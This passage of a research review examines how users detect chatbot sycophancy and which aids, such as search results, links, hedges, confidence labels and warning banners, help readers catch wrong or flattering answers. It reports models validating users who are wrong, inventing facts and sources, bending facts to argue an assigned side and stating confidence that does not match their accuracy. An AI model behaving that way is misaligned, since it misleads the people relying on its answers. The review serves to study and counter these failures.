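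Complaints about sycophancy also tend to draw on outside evidence. Noshin and colleagues searched a ChatGPT forum on Reddit and collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from some 54,000 users. Besides using the tests described earlier, people checked replies against books and web searches, and compared one release of ChatGPT with another. When someone posts a prompt and a suspiciously flattering reply on a forum, others can also try the same prompt and post what they get, which provides a comparison that a private chat lacks.

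However, users' memories are a weak basis for comparing releases. One user recalled that the April version of GPT-4o was objective and that versions after May were too agreeable. OpenAI dates its best-known sycophantic update to late April. The user may have meant the weeks before that update, but a developer would have to check such a report against the release history.

These users chose to post, so the number of posts can't show what share of ordinary users notice sycophancy. They also didn't agree that it was a fault. About 9.5% of the discussion was negative about this behaviour and 10% was positive, according to a rough count based on emotional words.

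People who find a serious fault may struggle to report it. According to *FLARE-AI* (2026), even experienced researchers have trouble working out where to send reports. Companies ask for different information on their forms, and a company that receives a report doesn't pass it on to others by default. If several models share a flaw, each developer may therefore see only a few of the complaints about it.

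### What developers can use feedback for

The evidence supports using feedback to detect changes between versions. A sudden rise in complaints is a good reason to investigate, but a lack of complaints, or a rise in approval, is weak evidence that a version is safe to release. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would block releases over problems such as hallucination, deception and personality, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to consider an early trial phase in which volunteers could give direct feedback.

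Feedback is also a reasonable way to choose which conversations experts check first, if users have agreed to share them. Developers should add a random sample of conversations that nobody flagged, because flags alone can't show how many errors users miss. They should also invite users to describe the problem in their own words. A comment like "It told me the opposite yesterday" is more useful than a tick beside "hallucination", because the checker can repeat the question and see whether the answer changes.

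Treating a thumbs-up as evidence that an answer is true has much less support, as does estimating how common each failure is from the number of complaints. Training directly on approval is even riskier unless someone has first checked whether the user was right.

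## Which aids help readers catch factual errors?

Developers can add aids that help people judge an answer as they read it, such as links, a confidence score or web search results. An aid works if readers reject more wrong answers without also rejecting more right ones. Many aids fail because they make readers more trusting, or more suspicious, of every answer. The aids that work mostly do so by giving readers evidence from outside the answer, so that they no longer have to judge from text alone.

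### Search results

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me if You Search*, tested search results with 560 US adults. Each participant rated three genuine, three subtly false and three grossly false answers to TruthfulQA questions. GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 wrote the answers in August 2024.

One group saw only the questions and answers. A second group also saw a screenshot of the top three Google results for each question. A third group got a search bar with an editable query already typed in, and had to run the search and upload a screenshot of what they found. Everyone rated each answer's accuracy, and their confidence in that rating, from 1 to 5.

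| Rating | Type of answer | No search results | Fixed results | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Genuine | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Accuracy | Subtly false | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Accuracy | Grossly false | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |
| Confidence | Genuine | 3.91 | 4.09 | 4.32 |
| Confidence | Subtly false | 3.53 | 3.57 | 3.73 |
| Confidence | Grossly false | 3.74 | 3.68 | 3.90 |

Both kinds of search helped. The fixed results lowered ratings of false answers and left ratings of genuine ones unchanged. People who did their own searches rated false answers about as low and genuine answers slightly higher. The gap in ratings between genuine and subtly false answers was 0.32 points without search results, 0.62 with fixed results and 0.74 with people's own searches.

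Even so, readers still rated the average subtly false answer on the "accurate" side of the scale. Without search results, they also found these answers more convincing than the subtle fabrications in the 2024 experiment on made-up answers, which readers without a warning rated 3.27. The two figures are only roughly comparable because the models and questions had changed.

Search results made people more confident mainly about genuine answers, and the increase was largest when people searched for themselves. For subtly false answers, no two groups differed significantly in confidence. For grossly false ones, people who searched for themselves were more confident than those given fixed results, but neither group differed significantly from people with no results.

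It is unclear why the fixed results didn't raise ratings of genuine answers, since about 91% of results in both groups contained a correct answer. Nahar and colleagues suggest that people are suspicious when a chatbot supplies evidence for its own claims. People may also have paid more attention to results they had fetched themselves.

The experiment favoured searching in two ways. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, which many websites correct, whereas a search about a rare drug interaction might find nothing useful. The third group also had to search, while someone at home can carry on reading without doing so. Nahar and colleagues cite research in which searching made people more likely to believe misinformation.

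### Links that people don't open

Many chatbots now add links to their answers, which help if people read them. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which 308 US adults each answered eight factual questions with the help of a fictional AI system called Theta, which was wrong on half of them. Theta's answers came with an explanation written by ChatGPT, three links from the AI search engine Perplexity, both, or neither. Each question had only two possible answers, so choosing the other one meant rejecting Theta's.

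| Added to the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22% | 33% |
| Explanation | 17% | 22% |
| Links | 32% | 27% |
| Explanation and links | 23% | 20% |

Without any aid, people rejected right answers more often than wrong ones. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, so the wrong answers often seemed more plausible. With links, people rejected fewer right answers and more wrong ones. The change for right answers was not significant by itself, but links had a significantly different effect on right and wrong answers, as a useful aid should.

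Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a link, and only 45 clicked on at least one in all four of the tasks that offered them. When people clicked, they rejected 37% of wrong answers, compared with 24% when they didn't. They also rejected fewer right answers (18% compared with 25%). Careful people may be more likely to click, so these figures don't show how much reading the links helped. Even when people clicked, they accepted 63% of the wrong answers, although the links were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

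People may also overestimate how much they have used sources. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) gave participants medical questions with AI answers that contained links. Participants reported basing about two thirds of their decisions partly on their own reading of the linked sources, but they had clicked a link in only about a third of cases. One participant explained that if a link's title matched the AI's answer, they "assumed it was the right answer".

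Bad links could make errors harder to catch, because an unopened link looks the same whether or not the page supports the claim. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* cites earlier research in which popular AI search engines often gave inaccurate sources or made statements that their sources didn't support. A reader who sees a link beside the invented Norwegian trial may take it as proof that the trial exists.

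This is a reason to show the evidence itself. The search experiment showed the fixed results beside the answer, so participants didn't have to click on anything. Readers could compare a short quotation from the source with the claim in a few seconds, but the system's developers would still have to make sure the quotation is genuine and in context.

### Explanations that persuade

Explanations are a less reliable aid. In the experiment with Theta, they made people accept more right answers and more wrong ones. They also reduced the benefit of links. People rejected 32% of wrong answers that came with links alone, but only 23% of those that came with both links and an explanation.

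Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, found a larger effect with an older model, GPT-3.5. They asked 80 online workers to judge whether claims were true. The claims came from a game in which people try to write statements that will fool others. Each worker judged 20 claims with one kind of help, with 16 workers per kind. The model's explanations, which began with a verdict, were right for 78% of the claims.

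| What people saw with the claim | Correct when the model's verdict was right | Correct when the model's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| The model's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

People who saw explanations were 74% accurate overall and those who saw passages were 73% accurate, compared with 59% for people who saw only the claim. People took about one minute per claim with explanations and two and a half with passages. But when the model was wrong, people did worse with its explanation than with no help.

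Showing readers the Wikipedia passages alongside the explanation didn't reliably protect them. They got 43% of these claims right, compared with 35% with the explanation alone, but the difference was not significant. They spent as long on each claim as people who had only the passages, so they probably read at least some of the evidence.

Which aid is better depends on how often the model is wrong. At these rates, readers would be more accurate with passages than with explanations if the model were wrong on more than about 30% of claims. Explanations would be better for a more accurate model, but readers would find the remaining errors harder to catch. For a claim about a drug dose, passages may still be worth the extra time.

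Readers can also catch an error when the explanation contradicts itself. Asked whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, Theta answered yes, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at 430 million. People rejected 30% of wrong answers with self-contradictory explanations, compared with 17% of those with consistent ones. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained contradictions, so differences between the questions may account for some of the gap. Si and colleagues also found that when people recognized an explanation as wrong, they had most often noticed that it contradicted itself.

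Readers can't rely on finding contradictions themselves, since 70% of people accepted Theta's answers even when the explanation was inconsistent. Software could look for contradictions and point them out. But contradictions may become rarer without answers becoming more accurate, as happened in the reading task in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

### Arguments from both sides

If one explanation is too persuasive, a system could also present the opposing case. Si and colleagues had GPT-3.5 argue both that a claim was true and that it was false, and showed people the two arguments side by side. This resembles a one-turn debate, except that the same model wrote both sides and neither argument was written in reply to the other.

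When the ordinary explanation was wrong, people judged 35% of claims correctly with it and 56% with both arguments. But when it was right, their accuracy fell from 87% with the explanation to 73% with both arguments. We can count a correct judgement on a claim the model got wrong as a hit, and an incorrect judgement on a claim it got right as a false alarm. Sensitivity (d') is then about 0.75 with either aid, so the second argument made people less inclined to follow the model without improving their ability to tell when it was right.

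At these rates, seeing both arguments would improve overall accuracy only if the model were wrong on more than 40% of claims, in which case improving the model would be more urgent than changing the interface.

The model's arguments could be bad and still sound reasonable. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. To argue against it, the model cited proposals for future missions as evidence that more than one spacecraft had already been there, then wrote that Neptune has 14 moons, as if that contradicted "more than 13". A careful reader can reject this argument without looking anything up. For another claim, the model changed a baseball manager's all-time ranking from fifth to third to support its assigned side, and nobody could detect that from the argument alone.

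People most often chose the side that seemed more convincing. In about a quarter of the cases that Si and colleagues analysed, the two arguments reached the same conclusion even though the model was supposed to argue for opposite ones. This agreement could be a useful sign that the other side has a weak case, but the model could also have made the same mistake twice.

A chatbot that criticises a claim in conversation can help readers while it is available. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) followed people over four weeks as they judged news-style misinformation before, during and after conversations with an AI that tried to correct them. They were much more accurate with its help, but they did not learn to spot false claims by themselves. Their accuracy without help fell from each session to the next, by 7.7 percentage points on items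 judged straight after the conversations and 3.5 points on items judged beforehand. Dependence on the AI could explain the steeper fall, but so could fatigue.

A second model's critique also has to be accurate. The second model may make the same errors as the first, and a persuasive but wrong critique could lead a reader to reject a correct answer.

### Hedges and confidence labels

A chatbot can warn readers about a particular answer by opening with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". Kim and colleagues tested such hedges on 404 US adults, who each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Some saw answers from an AI search engine that was wrong on half the questions, and others had no AI. The researchers based the AI's answers on real ones from Microsoft's Copilot in 2023. In two groups, they added hedges to a random half of the answers.

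| Type of answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| First-person group, no hedge | 44% | 8% |
| First-person group, "I'm not sure, but" | 52% | 11% |
| Impersonal group, no hedge | 33% | 5% |
| Impersonal group, "It's not clear, but" | 48% | 17% |

The hedges made people more suspicious but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Sensitivity (d') was about 1.3 with or without the first-person hedge, and the impersonal hedge lowered it from about 1.2 to 0.9. This is expected, because a hedge placed at random carries no information about which answers are wrong.

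A model that hedged only its wrong answers would help readers more. Going by the table, readers in the first-person group would then reject 52% of the wrong answers and only 8% of the right ones, for a d' of about 1.5. They would still accept nearly half of the wrong answers despite reading "I'm not sure".

Overall accuracy was 64% with no hedges and 73% with first-person hedges. That gain depends partly on the AI being wrong half of the time, which made suspicion more useful. People with no AI, who almost always searched the web, were right 74% of the time. On the questions that the AI got wrong, they were right 65% of the time, compared with 33% for people who saw its answers without hedges. They also took less time per question. For these questions, an ordinary web search worked better than an unreliable AI that hedged its answers.

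How much people rely on an answer depends heavily on the exact words used to express confidence. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on none of the answers introduced with "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's", on 52% of those introduced with "I'm pretty sure it's", and on 96% of those introduced with "I am certain it's". A model can therefore mislead people if its wording doesn't match its confidence, even when it has a good estimate of its own accuracy. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) tested older models (Gemini models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) and found that, when prompted to express uncertainty, they produced hedges that didn't match their actual uncertainty well.

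Numerical scores and labels have the same problem. In a much larger experiment, *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) showed each of 5,151 US adults who use AI a screenshot of one chatbot answer. The answer was about snake plant care, a physics problem or the dose of labetalol, a blood-pressure drug, and it was either right or wrong. The wrong labetalol answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg.

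Most participants also saw a sign of high or low confidence, such as a label, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a phrase accompanied by source icons. The researchers assigned these signs regardless of whether the answer was right. Among these participants, right answers got an average accuracy rating of 3.77 out of 5 and wrong ones 3.62. Answers marked as high confidence also averaged 3.77, and those marked as low confidence 3.62. The signs therefore affected ratings as much as correctness did, and their effect did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers.

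If the labels had always been correct, the gap between right and wrong answers would have grown from 0.15 to about 0.3 points. That is about a third of a standard deviation, so most readers still couldn't have told the answers apart. However, each participant saw only one answer, and people might take a label more seriously after learning that it was usually right.

Participants rated medical answers lower than the others, whether the answers were right or wrong. Knowing a subject is important seems to have made people warier but no better at recognising a dangerous dose.

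The labels may be weak partly because readers are unsure what they mean. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight people aged 16 to 29. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was correct, and others as the proportion of the answer that was accurate or that came from the source. One thought that high confidence meant the system had already checked its answer, so "I wouldn't need to do that", even though the label was designed to encourage checking.

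### Highlighting the doubtful parts

Highlighting could show readers which sentences to check, which a label for a whole answer can't do. One interviewee in the study by Warren and colleagues suggested it unprompted. Earlier experiments have had mixed results. Kim and colleagues see promise in work by Vasconcelos and colleagues on computer code and by Spatharioti and colleagues on AI search, particularly when the highlighting reflects accurate estimates of uncertainty. But Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which highlighting uncertain text reduced reliance on wrong answers and also made people reject more right ones. They cite another, by Do and colleagues, in which highlighting made answers easier to check and increased trust, though greater trust is an improvement only if the answers are reliable.

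Long answers may contain more doubtful passages than anyone has time to check. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) first asked 12 people to read long answers and mark anything that seemed uncertain. Readers were suspicious of both very specific details and vague statements, and some couldn't tell whether they doubted a passage. One said of a passage about history, "I was not sure whether I was actually uncertain about this part."

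The researchers then built a tool that groups doubtful material into passages, ranks them, explains why each might be wrong and suggests what to do about it. Eighteen people worked with limited resources to check long answers, using both this tool and a version with plain confidence cues. With the new tool, they checked more efficiently, directed their effort better and found the work less demanding.

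This suggests that guidance on what to check is more useful than scattered warnings. But the comparison was between two aids, so we can't infer how either would compare with an ordinary answer. The tool also depends on the model's own estimate of what is doubtful. If the model repeats a popular misconception with high confidence, the reader may check other claims and miss that one.

### Showing several answers

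Asking a model the same question several times can reveal confabulation, and an interface could do this for the reader. Lee and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *One vs. Many* with 252 people in the US and UK. Participants answered a factual question on their own, read one, two or three AI-written passages answering it, and then answered it again. They couldn't search for information.

When the passages agreed, or there was only one, nearly everyone who had disagreed with the AI switched to its answer. Of the 38 people who started with a wrong answer and saw only the right one, 36 switched, as did 18 of the 19 who started with the right answer and saw only a wrong one.

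When three passages disagreed, people gave up answers that the majority contradicted at about the same rate whether the majority was right or wrong. When two passages were right and one was wrong, 27 of 38 people (71%) gave up their wrong answer. When two were wrong and one was right, 11 of 16 (69%) gave up their right answer.

The researchers had decided which passages agreed. In real use, the aid would be more informative if a model's answers varied more when it was making something up, as Farquhar and colleagues' test assumes. But readers would probably take three matching answers as confirmation, even if the model was repeating a misconception.

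Inconsistent answers improved people's scores on questions about the content when there were two passages, but had no significant effect when there were three. With three, some readers seem to have counted how many passages gave each answer instead of comparing the reasons. One was confident because "Germany came out twice out of the three passages".

### Lessons in AI literacy

Puppart and Aru (2025) found that a short AI-literacy lesson did not reduce reliance on wrong advice, probably because people who know that chatbots make errors still can't tell which answers are wrong. The generic warning in the 2024 experiment on made-up answers did help a little, so reminders may work better when they appear beside the answer.

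*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports a better result from a workshop in one school. Two days later, students who had attended were better at regulating their use of a chatbot in a science task. Part of the test was whether they noticed that a suggested prompt left out information needed for the problem, which is a different skill from recognising a false answer. The researchers also assigned students by class timetable instead of individually at random, so the groups may have differed in scientific ability from the start.

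A lesson may do more good if it teaches a specific habit, such as opening the source for any number that affects a decision. It is unclear whether students would keep up the habit for more than two days.

### What users like

Users often prefer aids that don't improve their judgement, and rate a chatbot lower for aids that do. In the experiment with Theta, participants rated how well each answer was justified on a seven-point scale. Adding an explanation raised the rating from 2.6 to 5.5 for right answers and from 2.8 to 5.5 for wrong ones. Participants found links combined with an explanation most convincing, but they caught more errors with links alone.

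Search results helped people identify false answers, but Nahar and colleagues found that they also lowered the chatbot's overall rating from 3.55 to about 3.3 out of 5. People may have resented the extra work or discovered how often the chatbot was wrong. In the hedging experiment, "I'm not sure, but" reduced people's willingness to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5. The impersonal hedge had no such effect, although it did more harm to right answers.

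Stated preferences are also a poor guide to what people will use. In a survey of 1,000 US adults who use AI, Warren and colleagues found that 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot lacked confidence in health advice. Yet asking the chatbot about its confidence was among the least common ways of checking an answer, and confidence labels had little effect in the team's own experiment. About 95% said they verified answers at least some of the time, which is hard to reconcile with how few people click on links in experiments.

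A developer who chose between these aids by satisfaction ratings would therefore tend to keep the explanations and drop the search results. Unless noted otherwise, the table compares each aid with the same kind of answer without that aid.

| Aid | Study | Effect on wrong answers | Effect on right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed search results | Nahar and colleagues | Rated 0.3 to 0.4 points less accurate | No change |
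| Own search | Nahar and colleagues | Rated 0.2 to 0.4 points less accurate | Rated 0.2 points more accurate |
| Links | *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* | 32% rejected, up from 22% | 27% rejected, down from 33% |
| Explanation | *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* | 17% rejected, down from 22% | 22% rejected, down from 33% |
| Arguments for both sides, compared with one explanation | Si and colleagues | 56% judged correctly, up from 35% | 73% judged correctly, down from 87% |
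| "I'm not sure, but" | Kim and colleagues | 52% rejected, up from 44% | 11% rejected, up from 8% |
| Low-confidence label, compared with high | Warren and colleagues | Rated about 0.15 points less accurate | Rated about 0.15 points less accurate |
| Three answers that disagree, compared with answers that agree | Lee and colleagues | 69% switched to the AI's answer, down from 95% | 71% switched to the AI's answer, down from 95% |
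| Short AI-literacy lesson | Puppart and Aru | No reduction in reliance | – |

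## Which aids help against flattery and padding?

Warnings slightly lower people's opinion of a sycophantic chatbot, but experiments haven't clearly shown that they weaken its influence on what people believe or do. Changing the question that reaches the chatbot looks more promising, although researchers have mostly tested this by having other models grade the replies. The evidence on padding is only indirect.

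### Warning labels

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues tested warning labels on 2,610 people in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. Each participant discussed a conflict from their own life with GPT-4o for eight turns. The researchers told the model to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, so every participant's chatbot was sycophantic.

About a quarter of the participants saw no banner. The rest saw one of three banners, which stayed above the chat throughout. The basic banner stated only that the chatbot was AI and not human. The sycophancy banner warned, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The impact banner repeated that warning and added that this behaviour harms people's relationships and well-being.

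The table shows how each banner changed people's answers compared with no label, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Basic | Sycophancy | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | Not significant | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | Not significant | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | Not significant | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | Not significant | −0.15 | −0.11 |
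| Feeling in the right | −0.05 (not significant) | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | +0.03 (not significant) | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

The two explicit banners made people slightly more sceptical of the chatbot. If we picked one person who saw the sycophancy banner and one who saw no label, the first would find the chatbot less objective about 53% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect.

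The paper's title slightly overstates the finding about influence. The team decided in advance that an improvement of less than 0.15 standard deviations would be too small to matter. For participants' sense of being in the right, the 95% confidence intervals for the explicit banners extended to reductions of 0.19 and 0.20, so a worthwhile effect is still possible. The evidence against a worthwhile effect is firmer for willingness to repair the conflict, where the interval extended to an improvement of only 0.09 for the impact banner, though it reached 0.17 for the sycophancy banner.

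The label experiment is compatible with a reduction of at most 0.20 standard deviations, which would be about 0.3 points if the standard deviation is about 1.5 points. That would be small next to the effect of approval in Cheng and colleagues' live chats, which was 1.04 points on a seven-point scale.

Some participants may have ignored the banner, which would weaken every effect in the table. The experiment also had no honest chatbot for comparison. A banner that lowers trust in a sycophantic chatbot might lower trust in an honest one just as much, making people more suspicious but no better at telling the two apart.

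Ibrahim and colleagues also cite *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models* by Marvel and Ju (2026), in which warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic chatbots cause in political discussions. Ibrahim and colleagues' own experiment measured how people saw the chatbot and how much it influenced them. Participants didn't have to say whether a reply was sycophantic, made up or empty, so we can't tell whether warnings help people distinguish these faults.

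### Training people to prompt differently

Training people to write better prompts might do more than a warning, because it can change the chatbot's replies as well as the user's attitude to them. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene tested this in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) with 60 people who had little experience of chatbots. Participants ranked items by importance for survival in an imagined emergency, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o, and submitted a final version. They did this for two scenarios before the training and two after.

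Everyone watched a short video that mentioned sycophancy. Then 28 people learned general tips for clear prompts, while 32 learned to watch for unwarranted agreement and to prompt against it, for example by leaving out their own assumptions, asking for criticism and requesting supporting evidence.

Before using the chatbot, participants included an average of 2.2 items in their rankings that weren't in the experts' top six. The more of these errors they made, the more errors the chatbot's advice contained. The sycophancy training had no significant effect on how many of a user's errors the chatbot repeated, or on the accuracy of the final rankings. It did reduce the odds that the chatbot would repeat an error at exactly the same position in the ranking, by about three quarters relative to the control group. That would turn a 30% chance into 10%.

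Even that benefit is uncertain. Before the training, the chatbot had matched the trained group's rankings more closely than the control group's, so some of the difference may have disappeared without the training. With only 60 participants, the trial could also have been too small to detect a modest improvement in accuracy.

Koyuturk and colleagues point out that the model may have repeated users' mistakes because language models tend to reuse what is already in the conversation, including a user's draft ranking, and not because of sycophancy. Users could avoid this by asking for the chatbot's answer before giving their own, though the trial didn't test that habit separately.

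### Why a warning may not be enough

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest several reasons why their labels had so little influence. Sycophancy may work by making people feel understood and cared for, and none of the banners significantly reduced those feelings. People may also accept that flattery sways others while doubting that it sways them. The banner's wording makes this easy, because a user who is sure she behaved well can decide that "even when you are wrong" doesn't apply to her.

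A warning might backfire by making people think they understand the system. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research in which that sense of understanding made people rely more on AI advice.

Another reason is that the warning doesn't give users the information that a sycophantic reply leaves out. In three experiments on sycophantic chatbots by Rathje and colleagues, described in PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, one-sided facts caused the change in people's attitudes, while validation mainly increased their enjoyment. A warning about validation may therefore reduce enjoyment without making the one-sided facts less persuasive.

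This can happen even to someone who reasons perfectly. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* compares it to a prosecutor persuading a judge who knows that the evidence is selective. Suppose 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be guilty. With no evidence, she would convict nobody. The prosecutor designs an investigation that produces incriminating evidence against all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows exactly how the investigation works, but half of the defendants with evidence against them are guilty, so she convicts all 60.

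If a chatbot approves of every user, its approval carries no information, and a user who knows this should ignore it. But she may still find its reasons convincing. If it correctly tells her that her sister was late three times, a warning that it approves of everyone gives her no reason to reject that fact and no idea what her sister would say in reply.

The warnings about inaccurate answers in the 2024 experiment on made-up facts may have done slightly better because readers could compare a claim, such as one about Napoleon's height, with what they already knew. A reader warned about flattery has only her own opinion to compare with the chatbot's verdict, and the verdict was based on that opinion.

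### What this means for label laws

In an experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, a plain disclosure that the chatbot is AI had no detectable effect on anything they measured. They describe this kind of disclosure as the focus of recent proposals on social uses of the technology. They also mention California's SB 243, on companion chatbots, and New York's Senate Bill S9051B, on chatbot features considered unsafe for minors.

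Despite this result, the basic banner could still help someone who might otherwise mistake a chatbot for a person. Participants in a study of AI advice presumably knew they were talking to an AI, so they learned nothing new from the banner. They were also adults, about 60% of them between 25 and 44, while some of the proposals aim to protect children. But the experiment does give legislators good reason not to count on a disclosure to protect people from sycophancy.

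An alternative is to test the model before release. Cheng and colleagues proposed "behavioral" audits of this kind, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. With an audit, users don't have to notice anything. But a regulator would first have to choose a definition of sycophancy, and existing benchmarks use different ones.

### Turning a statement into a question

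A more direct approach is to hide the user's opinion from the model. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested this in *Ask Don't Tell* (2026). They took 40 debatable yes-or-no questions, such as "Do couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds?", and wrote ten non-question versions of each, ranging from a plain statement to "I am convinced that…".

The researchers gave all the versions to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o. The first two also graded the replies for excessive agreement, flattery and three similar faults, on a scale from 0 to 15. Replies to questions scored close to zero. Replies to statements scored higher, and scores rose further as the user sounded more certain. Replies were also more sycophantic when the user's view was phrased as "I believe" rather than "the user believes".

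The team next tried to reduce sycophancy in replies to statements. In one version, the model rephrased the statement as a question before answering. In another, a separate model did the rephrasing, so the model that answered never saw the original. The table shows how many replies under each approach would be more sycophantic than the median ordinary reply, as estimated by the researchers' statistical model.

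| Approach | Replies above that level |
|---|---|
| No special instruction | 50% |
| Instruction to answer "without being sycophantic" | 35% |
| Same model rephrases, then answers | 27% |
| Separate model rephrases | 16% |

The separate model probably worked best because a model can't easily adapt its answer to an opinion it wasn't given. The user's opinion may still show in the question, because believers and sceptics tend to ask about the same thing in different ways.

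The size of the practical benefit is unclear. Dubois and colleagues report a gap of 24 percentage points between questions and statements. If that means 24% of the scale, or 3.6 points, it is hard to reconcile with a median score of 1 out of 15, which means most replies were barely sycophantic to begin with. They also treat repeated replies to the same prompt, and both models' grades of each reply, as separate data points, so their very narrow margins of error understate the uncertainty.

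No human readers took part, so the experiment doesn't show that people judge the rephrased replies better or end up with more accurate views. The prompts were artificial, each conversation had only one turn, and the questions had no agreed answers. The researchers also warn that rephrasing could subtly change what a user meant, or make a reply seem cold to someone who wants emotional support.

*Ask Don't Tell*, the UK AI Security Institute's short summary of the work, suggests that developers add the rephrasing instruction to their systems and that users ask "Is X true?" instead of stating a belief. A system that only converts statements might not rephrase "I'm sure vitamin C prevents colds, so how much should I take?" because it already ends in a question. The user would do better to ask, "Does vitamin C prevent colds?"

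Telling a model not to be sycophantic has had mixed results. It helped somewhat in the institute's tests. Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, describes a simulation at Georgia Tech in which an instruction not to just agree cut replies that went along with delusions by 73.8%. But in tests of six models, *SWAY* (2026) found that an explicit instruction against sycophancy can increase it. *SWAY* measured how far a model's position shifts when the user's wording takes an opinion for granted, so the results may differ partly because the studies measured different things. Developers should test the exact instruction they plan to use.

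### Hearing the other side

An interface could also show a user the answer that her opponent would get. Naveed and Fain tested models with a version of this comparison. They gave each model accounts of the same conflict from both sides and counted how often it decided that neither narrator was to blame. A user who saw both replies side by side would have good reason to discount the one that favoured her. A limited search found no experiment that showed such pairs to users and measured their judgement.

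The chatbot would usually have to guess the opponent's account, and a study of *ASIDE* (2026) suggests how often such guesses need correcting. Two people who had been in a conflict used the system to reconstruct it together, and the AI drafted what each of them might have been thinking or feeling. In 142 decisions about drafts of their own side, participants accepted 65%, edited 30% and rejected 6%.

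One participant felt the exercise helped her see how her partner might view the conflict more objectively. Another thought the AI had made the conflict sound harsher than it was. In that study, the other person was there to correct the draft, but someone asking a chatbot about an absent sister would have to rely on the chatbot's guess and on her own written description of the events.

Hearing another side may also change people's view of their opponents more than their own position. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) studied conversations with chatbots that spoke for a political group and sometimes defied what people expected of that group. The conversations improved some perceptions of others but didn't make people's own attitudes less extreme. That could be enough to start a conversation in a family quarrel, but it would be less useful to somebody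 who has the facts wrong.

Chatbots that challenge users seem to make them think harder. Lee describes an experiment by Hall and Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot that validated them, one that challenged them, or a popular model with its default settings. People who were challenged felt they had learned more, and they wrote longer, more developed messages. But they enjoyed the conversation less than people who were validated, and were less keen to return. The default model had similar effects to the validating one.

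Naveed and Fain's policy discussions gave a similar result. People who talked to the version told to put accuracy before agreement were more likely to lose some confidence in their opinion than people who talked to the ordinary one, but they weren't significantly more likely to change it. Neither experiment shows that people's judgement improved, because the right answer to a relationship problem or a policy dispute is rarely clear. Longer messages could also mean that people were defending themselves.

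Making people warier of AI advice in general could lead them to ignore useful information. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people AI advice on 30 kinds of decision. The advice was measurably sycophantic, but on average it moved people away from their initial leanings, contrary to what most of the experts they surveyed had predicted. More sycophantic advice moved people away less. Apparently the useful information in the replies usually outweighed the flattery. An aid that removed only the sycophancy would preserve that information, unlike a warning that made people ignore the chatbot altogether.

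### Who would switch these aids on?

Aids that users must choose for themselves may not reach the people who need them most. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, most participants who were offered a choice of response styles preferred the sycophantic one. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants did not prefer greater sycophancy, so the preference may depend on the task. People probably want validation more when discussing a break-up than when seeking advice on a financial decision.

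University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (2026) reports that Sun and Wang have suggested chatbots should signal when they adapt a reply to the user, and let users adjust how much they do so. A signal on one reply would be more informative than a permanent banner, which is the same whether or not the chatbot is flattering anyone. To produce the signal, though, the system would need to estimate what it would have said without the user's opinion, and it could then show the user that answer.

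Ibrahim and colleagues suggest changing the default behaviour instead. A chatbot could give several perspectives, or ask the user questions about what happened before giving a verdict. A question such as "What did your sister say when you told her?" can bring out information that a one-sided account omits, and it may sound less hostile than disagreement. They propose this for future work and haven't tested it.

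### Aids against padding

None of the experiments described so far tested whether a tool for exposing padding helps readers judge answers better. The closest is Steyvers and colleagues' comparison of long and short explanations, which suggests that a length limit would reduce unearned trust but do little to help readers spot a bad answer.

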